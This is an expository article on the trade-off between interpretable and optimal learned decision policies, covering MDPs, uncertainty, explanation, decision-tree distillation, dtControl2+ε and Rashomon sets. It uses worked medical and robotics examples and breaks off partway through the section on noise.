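# Interpretability versus Optimality in Learned Decision Policies under Uncertainty

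## Policies, optimality and interpretability: the basic ideas

In decision theory and machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a decision-maker can observe. Examples include the rule a thermostat runs on and the treatment protocol a doctor follows. People used to write nearly all policies by hand, but computers now also learn them by trial and error or from records of past decisions. A learned policy may do better on its stated goal than any rule a person has written but be too complicated for anyone to follow how it arrives at an action. A policy is optimal if it does as well as possible on its goal, and interpretable if a person can follow how it works. People who build or use learned policies disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

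In septic shock, an infection makes a patient's blood pressure collapse. Doctors often raise the pressure with one drug, norepinephrine, and must judge when, if at all, to add another, vasopressin. Suppose a hospital can choose between two rules for this decision. The first, short enough to fit on a card, is to add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose passes a fixed level. The second is a large neural network that computes its advice from forty measurements an hour. Slightly more patients survive under the network, but no doctor can say why its advice differs between two patients who look alike. The doctor at the bedside has to judge whether the network is wrong about this patient, with little to go on except the claim that it does better on average.

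The card and the network are invented, but the decision about vasopressin is real. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used machine learning on data from 14,453 patients to look for the best rule for starting the drug. According to Lesnick, a clinician who reviewed the study, the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower for patients whose treatment happened to match the rule. Nobody assigned patients to the rule at random, so other differences between them may explain part of that result. Lesnick called it interesting but not yet a reason to practise differently. More broadly, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports a prevailing view that neural network policies are not ready for high-stakes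 fields such as healthcare.

### Decision processes and the value of a policy

The usual mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores the immediate result. It is called Markov because it assumes that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the relevant history can always be included in the description of the state. A more serious difficulty is that the decision-maker sometimes cannot see the whole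 state, as with an infection that no test measures directly. The best policy then depends on beliefs about the hidden part, and computing it is usually infeasible.

A policy, written π, names an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its value from a state s is the total reward it brings on average:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over chance, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value among the standard pitfalls of the field. An action can bring a poor reward now and still have a high value because it leads to higher rewards later.

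An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. The optimal value V* satisfies a condition known as Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

In each state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state.

A small example shows the arithmetic. An imaginary patient is each day either well or ill. A day in good health counts 1, a day of illness counts 0, and a day on medication costs 0.2 for the side effects. Without medication, a well patient stays well with probability 0.9 and an ill one recovers with probability 0.3. With medication the figures are 0.95 and 0.6. Let γ be 0.9. For the policy "treat only when ill", the definition of value gives two equations:

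V(well) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(well) + 0.1 V(ill)]

V(ill) = −0.2 + 0.9 × [0.6 V(well) + 0.4 V(ill)]

Solving them gives a value of 8.52 for a patient who starts well and 6.88 for one who starts ill. The same calculation gives the values of the three other policies that assign a fixed action to each state.

| Policy | Value, starting well | Value, starting ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only when ill | 8.52 | 6.88 |
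| Never treat | 8.04 | 5.87 |
| Always treat | 7.34 | 5.88 |
| Treat only when well | 7.13 | 5.20 |

"Treat only when ill" is the best policy whether the patient starts well or ill. We can confirm this with Bellman's equation, without the table. Medicating a well patient for one day and then returning to the policy yields 8.39, less than the 8.52 from following the policy throughout. Leaving an ill patient unmedicated for one day and then returning to the policy yields 6.63, less than the 6.88 from following it throughout.

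Often a policy that comes close to the optimum is good enough. A policy π is ε-optimal if

|V(π) − V*| ≤ ε

where V(π) is its value from the starting state, V* is the optimal value from that same state, and ε is whatever margin the user will accept. "Never treat" falls 0.48 short for a patient who starts well, so it is ε-optimal for a margin of 0.5. For a patient who starts ill it falls 1.01 short, and the same margin rules it out. So a claim that some simple rule "costs almost nothing" always needs the question: from which starting point? The loss may look small only because the situations in which it is large are rare.

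That rarity also makes near-optimal policies useful. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns computed policies into decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions ending in actions. In its example, a robot on a hillside, drawn as a grid, has to reach a spot in need of repair without hitting obstacles, and each move carries a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The optimal policy is a table with dozens of entries. An exact tree for it has 33 nodes, counting both questions and actions. Simplifications such as leaving out squares that the robot never reaches under that policy reduce the tree to 21 nodes at no loss. With ε set at 0.001, which allows a loss of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success, five nodes are enough. The robot goes up to the top edge, right to the border, then down. This policy is slightly worse than the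 optimal one because the robot may slide back into an obstacle while climbing, but a person can learn it in one reading.

### How a machine finds a policy

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can solve for the optimal policy directly. Usually they are unknown. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that instead use experience to search for a good policy.

Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a running estimate, for every pair of state and action, of the total reward that will follow from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the estimate for medicating an ill patient is 5. The program tries it, receiving a reward of −0.2, and the next day the patient is well, a state with an estimated value of 8. This experience gives a new estimate of −0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7. Because one recovery could be luck, the program moves its old estimate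 only part of the way, say a tenth of the difference, from 5 to 5.2. After many such corrections the estimates settle down, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Much of the opacity comes from this change, because the policy then consists of many numerical weights that mean nothing to a reader individually.

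A program learning by trial and error must sometimes try actions that look worse, because if it only repeats the action that looks best, it will never discover that another was better. Such experiments are harmless in a video game but can harm patients, so much medical work learns only from data already collected, an approach that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*, for instance, applies this approach to a registry of patients with a common stomach infection to find which first treatment is most likely to clear the infection in each patient.

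Learning a policy from medical records is difficult because doctors' reasons for choosing each treatment distort comparisons between treatments. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions for a chronic bowel disease, patients on stronger doses improved more on average, but doctors had also given stronger doses more often to sicker patients, so the raw averages compare different kinds of people. Statistical corrections for this rest on assumptions, and the value of a policy that nobody has yet tried is an estimate that can be wrong.

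### Three kinds of uncertainty

The phrase "under uncertainty" covers different kinds of uncertainty, which need quite different remedies. In the example above, an ill patient who takes the medication still has a 40% chance of being ill tomorrow. This is chance, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates it with the video game Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is random however well the player knows the game. The definition of value already accounts for chance by averaging over the possible outcomes.

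Uncertainty about the model of the world, including its probabilities, is usually called epistemic uncertainty. In the game example, a designer faces it when they do not know in advance which game the program will have to play. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, compare someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair with someone about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Neither can say how the next toss will land, but only the first has good grounds for putting the chance of heads at a half. Epistemic uncertainty matters because a wrong probability can change which policy is optimal. If the medication brings recovery with probability 0.35 rather than the 0.6 the model assumed, "treat only when ill" is worth 7.86 to a patient who starts well, and "never treat", still worth 8.04, becomes the optimal policy. More data can reduce this kind of uncertainty, which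 according to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) is what distinguishes it from chance. In practice the two are mixed, because the unknown quantity is often itself a probability.

No trial of the drug, however large, can settle whether a day of side effects should count as a loss of 0.2. A patient who minds them more might put the loss at 0.8, in which case "treat only when ill" is worth 7.78 from a healthy start and "never treat" again scores higher. Bradley and Drechsler call this normative uncertainty and note that it can remain after every factual question has an answer. It may also take the form of open disagreement between people who are each sure of their own view. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research institute RAND, counts such disagreement as "deep" uncertainty, along with disputes over models and probabilities. Doubt about the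 goal reaches further than the other two kinds of uncertainty because it calls into question the objective used to score policies, and an optimum is only as good as that objective.

One could treat all of this uncertainty as a single kind by attaching a probability to each possible recovery rate and each possible disutility of the side effects, then averaging. Bradley and Drechsler think that conversions of this kind often work in part, but that recasting a question about values as a question about facts produces a factual question on which precise probabilities are harder to justify than before. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it fits the medical case reasonably well, since it is hard to say what would count as evidence for a 30% probability that the side effects "really" have a disutility of 0.8.

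A decision problem is subjective, in the sense that matters most for judging policies, when the reward depends on whose preferences go into it. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study of medical decisions, allows for patients and care providers with different preferences, and cites reviews which found that changing the reward can fundamentally change the policy an algorithm recommends. (Decision theorists also use "subjective probabilities" to mean a person's own degrees of belief, which concern the facts rather than the goal.) A problem is context-sensitive when the transition probabilities or the rewards vary from one setting to another. A contextual Markov decision process formalizes this by making both depend on a fixed background factor that the decision-maker cannot observe. If the medication works with probability 0.6 in one hospital and 0.35 in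 another with older patients, then "treat only when ill" is the best policy in one hospital but not the other. The daily record of "well" and "ill" does not show which hospital it comes from.

### Interpretable, explained and expected behaviour

The terms for how well people can understand a policy are less settled than those for optimality. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, found that many papers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably while others draw fine distinctions between them. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and reports no consensus on how to classify the methods. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, say it is still an open question how to define and measure a policy's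 interpretability without user studies. One clear usage, which Krajna and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand as they stand and "explainable" for models that need an explanation afterwards.

In this sense, a policy is interpretable when its form lets a person follow how it gets from a situation to an action. Examples include a short list of rules, a small decision tree and a simple equation. These types of policy are not always interpretable, however. The five-node tree for the hillside robot is, but a tree with ten thousand nodes is hardly more readable than a neural network. Kinská and colleagues add that even a small tree can be too hard to follow if the question at each branch is complicated. Interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. A policy is opaque when people cannot follow its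 workings at all.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, or of a whole policy, produced after the fact. One common technique is to build a surrogate. Researchers run the opaque policy, record its actions in many situations, and fit a small decision tree to imitate them. People can then read the tree, but as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns, what they understand is "not the original policy". If the tree matches the policy in 97 situations out of 100, then in the other three it gives a reason for an action the policy did not take. The tree may also match poorly in situations that were not recorded.

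An explanation can also satisfy people without being sound, a distinction that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) draw in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan and gives the lack of collateral as the reason. If the explanation is sound, the decision should change once the applicant produces collateral; otherwise the explanation is only plausible. People may well be content with plausible explanations, so Sreedharan and colleagues advise against training systems to produce whatever explanations users like best. What counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung disease who lives near a waste incinerator. His address explains the disease to someone who knows about incinerators but not where he lives, while someone who knows the address needs to hear what the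 smoke does to the lungs.

Sreedharan and colleagues define explicability as how closely an agent's behaviour matches what an observer expects, measured by the distance between the agent's plan and the plans the observer has in mind. It does not depend on the agent's inner workings. Surprising behaviour does not indicate a mistake. They remark that people would be startled to see a toddler play the optimal move in a chess game. The move is correct but clashes with what people believe about toddlers.

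Either of these properties can occur without the other. A neural network that steers a delivery robot straight down an empty corridor behaves as everyone expects, though nobody can trace the calculation, so the behaviour is explicable but the policy is opaque. Conversely, anyone can inspect the five-node policy of the robot on the hillside, but a passer-by who does not know about the sliding may wonder why the robot starts by climbing to the top edge. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot avoids the direct route to its goal because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who has not thought about the arm finds the detour odd. Telling the observer about the arm would be a post-hoc explanation, in this case a sound one, and would change what the observer expects without changing the robot's route.

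A policy that people understand is not necessarily a good one. "Always treat" and "never treat" are the easiest rules in the table above to remember, but "always treat" lowers a healthy patient's value by 1.18 points. The colitis study estimated the reward of six policies, and the highest raw score, 0.864, went to "always intensify", which gives every patient the stronger dose at every visit. The doctors' actual practice scored 0.063. "Always intensify" was therefore optimal among the policies compared, and it was simple to state. But it was bad medicine, because the raw score left out the burden of treatment, and patients whose disease was quiet would have taken drugs they did not need. The rule's simplicity makes this fault easy to find, but a doctor who finds it still has to decide what the score should have counted.

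## How much performance an interpretable policy gives up

To say how much an interpretable policy gives up, we first have to fix the objective and decide which policies count as interpretable. The price of interpretability is then the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the best policy that counts:

price = V* − max over π in Π_I of V(π)

Here Π_I is the set of interpretable policies. Suppose that, for the imaginary patient who is either well or ill, only rules that choose the same action every day count as interpretable. If the patient starts well, the best such rule is "never treat", and the performance loss is 0.48. If the patient starts ill, "always treat" is slightly better, and the loss is about 1. The best rule therefore depends on the patient's starting state, whereas without the restriction a single policy was best from both.

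Experiments seldom measure directly how much performance an interpretable policy gives up, because in a large problem nobody knows either of the two values in the formula. Researchers usually train a neural network, obtain a tree by some method, and compare their scores. The gap between the scores may not equal the performance given up, because the method may have missed the best tree, which widens the gap, and the network may have fallen short of the optimum, which narrows it. A tree can even outscore the network, though no tree can beat the optimal policy.

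### Building a model one step at a time

The performance given up depends on how interpretable the policy must be, so *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) computes a curve rather than a single number. The paper covers predictive models rather than policies, but its framework needs only a set of models and a loss for each, and the value a policy gives up can serve as that loss.

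They start from how people read a model, which is one question at a time for a tree and one weight at a time for a weighted sum. An interpretable step is a small change, such as adding a question to a tree or changing one weight. An interpretable path is a series of steps from an empty model to the finished one. The simplest measure of complexity is the number of steps on the shortest path, which is the number of questions for a tree and the number of nonzero weights for a weighted sum. Finding the model with the lowest loss for each number of steps gives a curve, known as a Pareto front, that shows how much accuracy each further step adds.

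Counting steps doesn't fully measure interpretability, though. Bertsimas and colleagues fit trees that tell two species of iris apart by their petals, using 50 flowers. Two of the trees each have three questions and misclassify two flowers. In the first tree, the opening question separates the species fairly well and the other two refine the result. In the second, the opening question leaves many flowers on the wrong side and makes sense only after reading the whole tree.

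Their second example estimates a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A reader who starts with the height term has a passable formula, with an error of 1.13, before adding weight. Starting with the weight term gives a formula in which heavier children are younger, and its error is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from ignoring both measurements. Choosing the best first step instead lowers the error to 0.42, but the best second step from there reaches only 0.39, still above 0.25. A formula that makes good sense after one step can therefore be less accurate when complete.

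To take account of this, Bertsimas and colleagues score a path by the costs of all the models along it:

L = γ c(m₁) + γ² c(m₂) + … + γᴷ c(m_K)

A lower score means a more interpretable path, and a model's score is that of its most interpretable path. (This γ is a parameter of the measure, not the discount factor.) When γ is very large, the score effectively counts the steps, and when γ is close to zero, the earliest steps matter most. The data don't determine γ, and Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the choice between a sensible start and an accurate finish depends on the user. The performance loss they compute therefore always depends on one particular definition of interpretability.

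### Interpretability as a constraint on learning

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone sorts a large set of classifiers, H, into interpretable ones and others without looking at the training data. Requiring interpretability then means making the learning algorithm search the interpretable subset, H_I, instead of all of H. In either case, the algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples.

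The error of that classifier on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any classifier in the set could achieve, and estimation error is how much the chosen classifier's error exceeds that minimum. A constraint cannot reduce approximation error, because the best interpretable classifier also belongs to H, but it can reduce estimation error, because a smaller set is likely to contain fewer classifiers that fit the training examples by luck.

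Suppose the best possible network misdiagnoses 10% of patients and the best possible short tree 12%. With 300 records to learn from, the algorithm might find a network that misdiagnoses 15% and a tree that misdiagnoses 13%, so the tree would be the better choice. With 300,000 records, both would come close to their best, and the network's error rate would be about two percentage points lower. The constraint does not reduce accuracy if H_I contains a classifier about as good as the best in H, which some researchers expect to be common when data are noisy, or if data are so scarce that the benefit of searching a smaller class offsets the gap between the best classifiers.

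How much data counts as scarce depends on how flexible the classifiers are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in a set can label in every possible way. The standard bound on estimation error scales with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples, so once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of H, restricting the choice to H_I can reduce estimation error only slightly. Dziugaite and colleagues add that even moderate data can favour the larger set if H contains a nearly perfect classifier and H_I does not, because estimation error in H can then fall much faster than the square root suggests.

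The constraint can also increase computing time. A rule of the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a list of conditions that must all hold, is fairly readable. But no fast algorithm can reliably find such a rule that fits the data unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A fast algorithm does exist if the answer can instead be a list of three-way alternatives that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 64,000 possible alternatives, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to follow. In this case a good readable rule exists and gives up no accuracy, but it is hard to find.

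### How dtControl2+ε trades value for size

When a complete model of the problem is available, a computer can calculate the performance loss exactly. Kinská and colleagues built dtControl2+ε for this situation. The user sets a margin ε, and the tool looks for a small decision tree whose performance is within ε of optimal.

The tool first calls Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, to compute the optimal value and an optimal policy. It can then list, for each state, several actions that the tree may take without loss. Longer lists can make the tree smaller, because it needs no question to separate neighbouring states that share an acceptable action. The tool lists an action only if it also has some chance of bringing the goal closer. For example, suppose the goal is to reach the street from either of two connected rooms, each with its own door to the street. Moving to the other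 room loses nothing, since the street is still within reach, but a policy that always does so never gets there.

Next, the tool drops states in which the choice makes little or no difference. The policy never reaches some of these states, like the unused squares on the hillside. In others, every available action is acceptable, or every route leads to the same later state. The tool also drops a state if the best and worst possible behaviour from there on differ by less than ε in their chance of success. Because the worst case already includes bad choices in every later state, mistakes in several such states cannot lower the chance of success by more than ε in total. In the benchmark tests, less than 1% of a model's states remained on average after these cuts.

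The cuts that don't reduce performance shrank the robot's tree from 33 nodes to 21. Shrinking it to five nodes requires the margin of 0.001, and is possible because a mistake in a rarely reached state has little effect on the average. The loss is at most the chance of reaching the state times the damage done there. If the robot reaches some square in one run out of 2,000, even certain failure there lowers its overall chance of success by only 0.0005. When the tool grows the tree, it can weight each state by how often simulated runs visit it, and it stops adding questions once most states in a branch have the same action. To prune the tree, it takes each question that has only actions below it, tries replacing it with a single action, and recalculates the value of the whole tree. It keeps the replacement that lowers the value least and repeats until any further cut would exceed the margin.

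Some of these shortcuts are risky, because a state that simulated runs rarely visit may still be crucial. So Storm calculates the value of the tree and compares it with the optimum. If the loss is greater than ε, the tool makes the shortcuts more cautious and builds the tree again. The guarantee is exact, but only for the given starting state and model. If the real slope makes the robot slide 20% of the time instead of 10%, the loss could exceed ε.

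Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 problems, most of them from a standard collection for verification research. With ε at 0.01, the tree had at most 15 nodes, which they regard as an explainable size, in 30 of the problems. In 18 of the problems it had a single node, so the policy always takes the same action and chooses at random where that action is unavailable. Most of the gain came at a much smaller allowed loss, as the number of trees of explainable size rose from 15 with no allowed loss to 28 with an allowed loss of one millionth. Part of that rise may come from problems that the tool could not process at zero loss because of numerical instability.

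Some of the problems need hardly any policy. For a protocol that lets several processes share a resource, the older tool dtControl2 produced a tree of 171,373 nodes. The new tool produced one node, because every choice in every reachable state leads to success. A model of two stations that share a communication line is more informative. dtControl2 needed 125 nodes for it, while the new tool needed five at a margin of one millionth and three at 0.01. The three-node tree omits the branch for handling collisions. This barely affects the average, but an engineer can no longer find out from the tree what the policy does in a collision.

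| Rival tool | How it works | Comparison with the smallest dtControl2+ε trees |
|---|---|---|
| dtControl2 | Represents a computed policy exactly | Always larger, and over 100 times larger in 12 of 38 problems |
| dtNESt | Repeatedly shrinks parts of a dtControl2 tree | Never smaller, and over 10 times larger in 10 problems |
| dtPaynt | Searches for the shallowest suitable tree | Solved only 15 problems, with larger trees in 9 |
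| A 2015 method, rebuilt for the test | Learns from simulated runs | Always larger, and sometimes lost more than ε |

The comparison somewhat favours the new tool. Its result for each problem is the smallest tree from twelve configurations, and dtControl2 and dtNESt were run with no allowance for lost performance. However, dtControl2 cannot use such an allowance, and dtNESt did worse with one. Even with no loss allowed, the new tool's trees were typically about ten times smaller than dtControl2's, so the allowance explains only part of the advantage.

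### Distillation, pruning and direct training

Most learned policies come from data or trial and error, without an exact model to check them against. Distillation, the usual way to get a readable version, fits a tree or short program to the recorded actions of a trained network. Researchers build surrogates the same way, but a surrogate describes a network that stays in use, whereas a distilled tree replaces it. The tree therefore has to perform well, but it need not be faithful to the network. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the network redundant. They instead learn a linear policy directly, which scores each action by a weighted sum of features. They report that it matched or beat the alternatives in simulations and on data from the Chinese companies Kuaishou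 and Taobao.

Plain copying works poorly for a sequence of decisions because small errors take the tree into situations that the network never reached, so the recorded data has no examples of them. DAgger lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and refits the tree on all the data so far. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that DAgger clearly outperformed plain copying. They distilled about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks, including trees, linear policies and very small networks. The small policies almost always matched the large networks on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for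 the game Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, compared with 20 for Pong.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) give scores for individual tasks. They distilled networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold the actions. Six of their ten tasks show the range of results.

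| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the tree scores about half as much as the network. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves are too few for these tasks, in which case the loss comes from the limit on the tree's size. But poor copying of the network could also explain the loss, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. On LunarLander, the network did worse than the tree, possibly because it had overfitted. The network scored 149 points, well below the 200 that usually count as solving the task, so a better network might have removed the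 tree's advantage.

A policy can also reach a passing score and still perform much worse than a neural network. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points in their 2025 comparison. Ringer and Tokic's tree would easily pass that threshold, even though it scores 44% less than the network.

Few people could read a tree with a thousand leaves, so Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning theirs. The first cuts off everything below a certain depth. The second merges branches in which nearly all the recorded situations called for the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, counts how often the policy uses each node, removes the least used ones and runs the policy again. If the score has dropped too far, it rejects the cut and tries a smaller one. This check resembles the one in dtControl2+ε, but uses an estimate from trial runs instead of an exact value.

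In a version of the spacecraft task with continuous controls, the full tree of 1,024 leaves scored an average of 236.5. A tree with 116 leaves scored 137.9, but one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, or 78% of the network's score. A smaller tree therefore does not always score worse, though the reported spread around these averages ranges from 91 to 164 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

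A more basic weakness of distillation is that the tree that best imitates a network may not earn the most reward. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, demonstrate this on a grid of four squares with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one question is optimal here. It goes right in the left column and down otherwise. All actions are equally good at the goal, and some optimal policies go left there. Such a policy uses three actions, but a tree with one question can output only two. The fitted tree may then keep the pointless step left and lose the step down that leads to the goal.

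The obvious remedy is to train the tree directly on the reward. Kohler and colleagues examine a method for this that Topin and colleagues proposed in 2021. At each step, the program can either test the state, such as whether x is at most 1, or take an action in the world. A series of tests followed by an action corresponds to one path through a tree. A reward or penalty for each test controls how many tests the finished tree will contain. For this to work, the program must choose using only the test results, because it would not need the tests if it had access to the full state.

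This restriction turns the task into a partially observable decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The task is especially hard because the policy can use only its current observation, not earlier ones. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Before the first question, the program could be in any of the squares, so Q-learning estimates an action's value as an average over them, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. These weights change whenever the policy does, so correcting one estimate can make others wrong. As with the patient limited to one action, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point.

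On the four-square grid, Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs. When it had access to the full state and did not have to produce a tree, it found an optimal policy in 50%. In a related set of runs, the most common result was a tree with no questions, which repeats one action forever. Kohler and colleagues also tried a classification task, in which actions do not affect what comes next and the weights stay fixed. The same algorithms reliably found the best tree there, which suggests that partial observability caused the earlier failures. They recommend using imitation, or fixing the shape of the tree in advance and training only its contents. Their experiments cover one way of training trees directly, but failure on such a small problem suggests that larger ones would also be difficult.

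Another way to avoid the network is to search among whole programs. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, do this for factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their system, ProRL, makes random changes to a short if-else program, tunes the numbers in each variant, tests the variants on complete schedules and keeps the best. It avoids the difficulty with Q-learning because it needs no value estimates for separate observations. Hu and colleagues report better results than both standard scheduling rules and neural network policies, even after only 100 training runs. The search is easier because the programs only choose among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as doing the shortest task first.

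### What tree size leaves out

Nodes and leaves are easy to count, but none of the tree experiments above tested whether people could follow the resulting trees. A policy with few conditions can still be hard to follow. One of ProRL's programs has only two, but the first multiplies five measures of the factory's state by weights such as 0.79 and −1.84, adds 1, and checks whether the total is above zero. A manager looking at the factory floor could hardly guess which branch applies. Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that a larger tree that asks about familiar things may be easier to read than a smaller one that does not.

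How interpretable a policy is also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Kohler and colleagues (2025) distinguish between working out a single action and reading the whole policy. They estimated the effort of the first by the time a computer needs to produce an action, and the effort of the second by the policy's size in bytes. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, because software shortcuts would otherwise have hidden the differences. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

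A decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but if it is evenly balanced, each decision involves only ten of them. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and four possible actions has 484 parameters, and every decision involves nearly all of them. The tree therefore makes it easier for a doctor to check one recommendation, but a regulator who wants to know how the policy behaves in general may find it no clearer than the network.

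Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. This agreement gives some support for using the measures to compare broad types of model. But those studies dealt with classification, and they do not show that people can understand a policy of 15 nodes or that they fail to understand one of 50. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people make better decisions with a policy they can read.

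Small size helps even if no person reads the policy, because a computer can check more quickly whether the policy ever does something dangerous. For instance, it can check whether the policy would push the spacecraft downwards in any state close to the ground. In Kohler and colleagues' tests on networks, such checks took much longer as the networks grew.

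## When noise makes a simple policy as good as a complex one

On some of the control tasks above, a small tree matched a neural network, and on others it scored half as much. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues at Duke University have a theory of when a simple model will predict as well as a complex one. In their theory, the deciding factor is noise, the part of an outcome that no model can predict from the recorded information. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years depends partly on whether he happens to find a job, which court files don't record.

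### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four people describe the same crime differently. The Rashomon set collects the models that come close to the best one:

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

Here F is the class of models being considered, L̂(f) is the share of training examples that model f gets wrong, f̂ is the model with the lowest share, and θ is how far above that share a model can be and still belong to the Rashomon set. For decisions, the counterpart of the Rashomon set is the set of ε-optimal policies. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set. Suppose a hospital considers 10,000 possible decision trees for predicting which patients will return within a month. The best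 tree is wrong about 30% of past patients, and 200 trees are wrong about 32% or fewer. With θ at 0.02, the Rashomon set contains those 200 trees and the ratio is 2%.

When a larger share of the models in a class are nearly as good as the best one, it is more likely that one of these good models is also simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If we pick 526 models at random before seeing any data and call them the simple ones, there is at least a 99% probability that the best of them will do almost as well as the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1% of the models are nearly as good as the best, we need to pick 5,156 to get the same guarantee.

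Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that readable models are not a random sample, so they add a second argument. Suppose every complex model has a simple one close by, with nearly the same predictions and loss. Then a Rashomon set wide enough to hold a complex model and its close neighbours must also contain a simple model, and a wider set contains more simple models. This second argument is necessary because the measured Rashomon ratios are tiny. For trees of depth seven, the ratios that Semenova and colleagues count as large are around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so a random sample of any practical size would miss the good models.

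### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data lead to high Rashomon ratios. The first of their four steps is that noise raises the variance of a model's error. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and recording errors then reverse one outcome in five at random. The model now appears to be wrong about 26% of patients, and the variance of its error on a single patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

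Higher variance makes the training data a worse guide to new cases. With 100 patients, the typical chance fluctuation in the measured error rate grows from 3 percentage points to 4.4, so a model can more easily look good by luck. Semenova and colleagues express this as a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for every model whose true error is close to the minimum:

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ))

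L(f) is the model's error rate on new cases, n is the number of training examples, |R| is the number of models whose true error rates are close to the best, and σ² is the largest variance among those models. Nobody can calculate the bound in practice, since it depends on true error rates, but it shows that the possible gap widens as noise increases σ².

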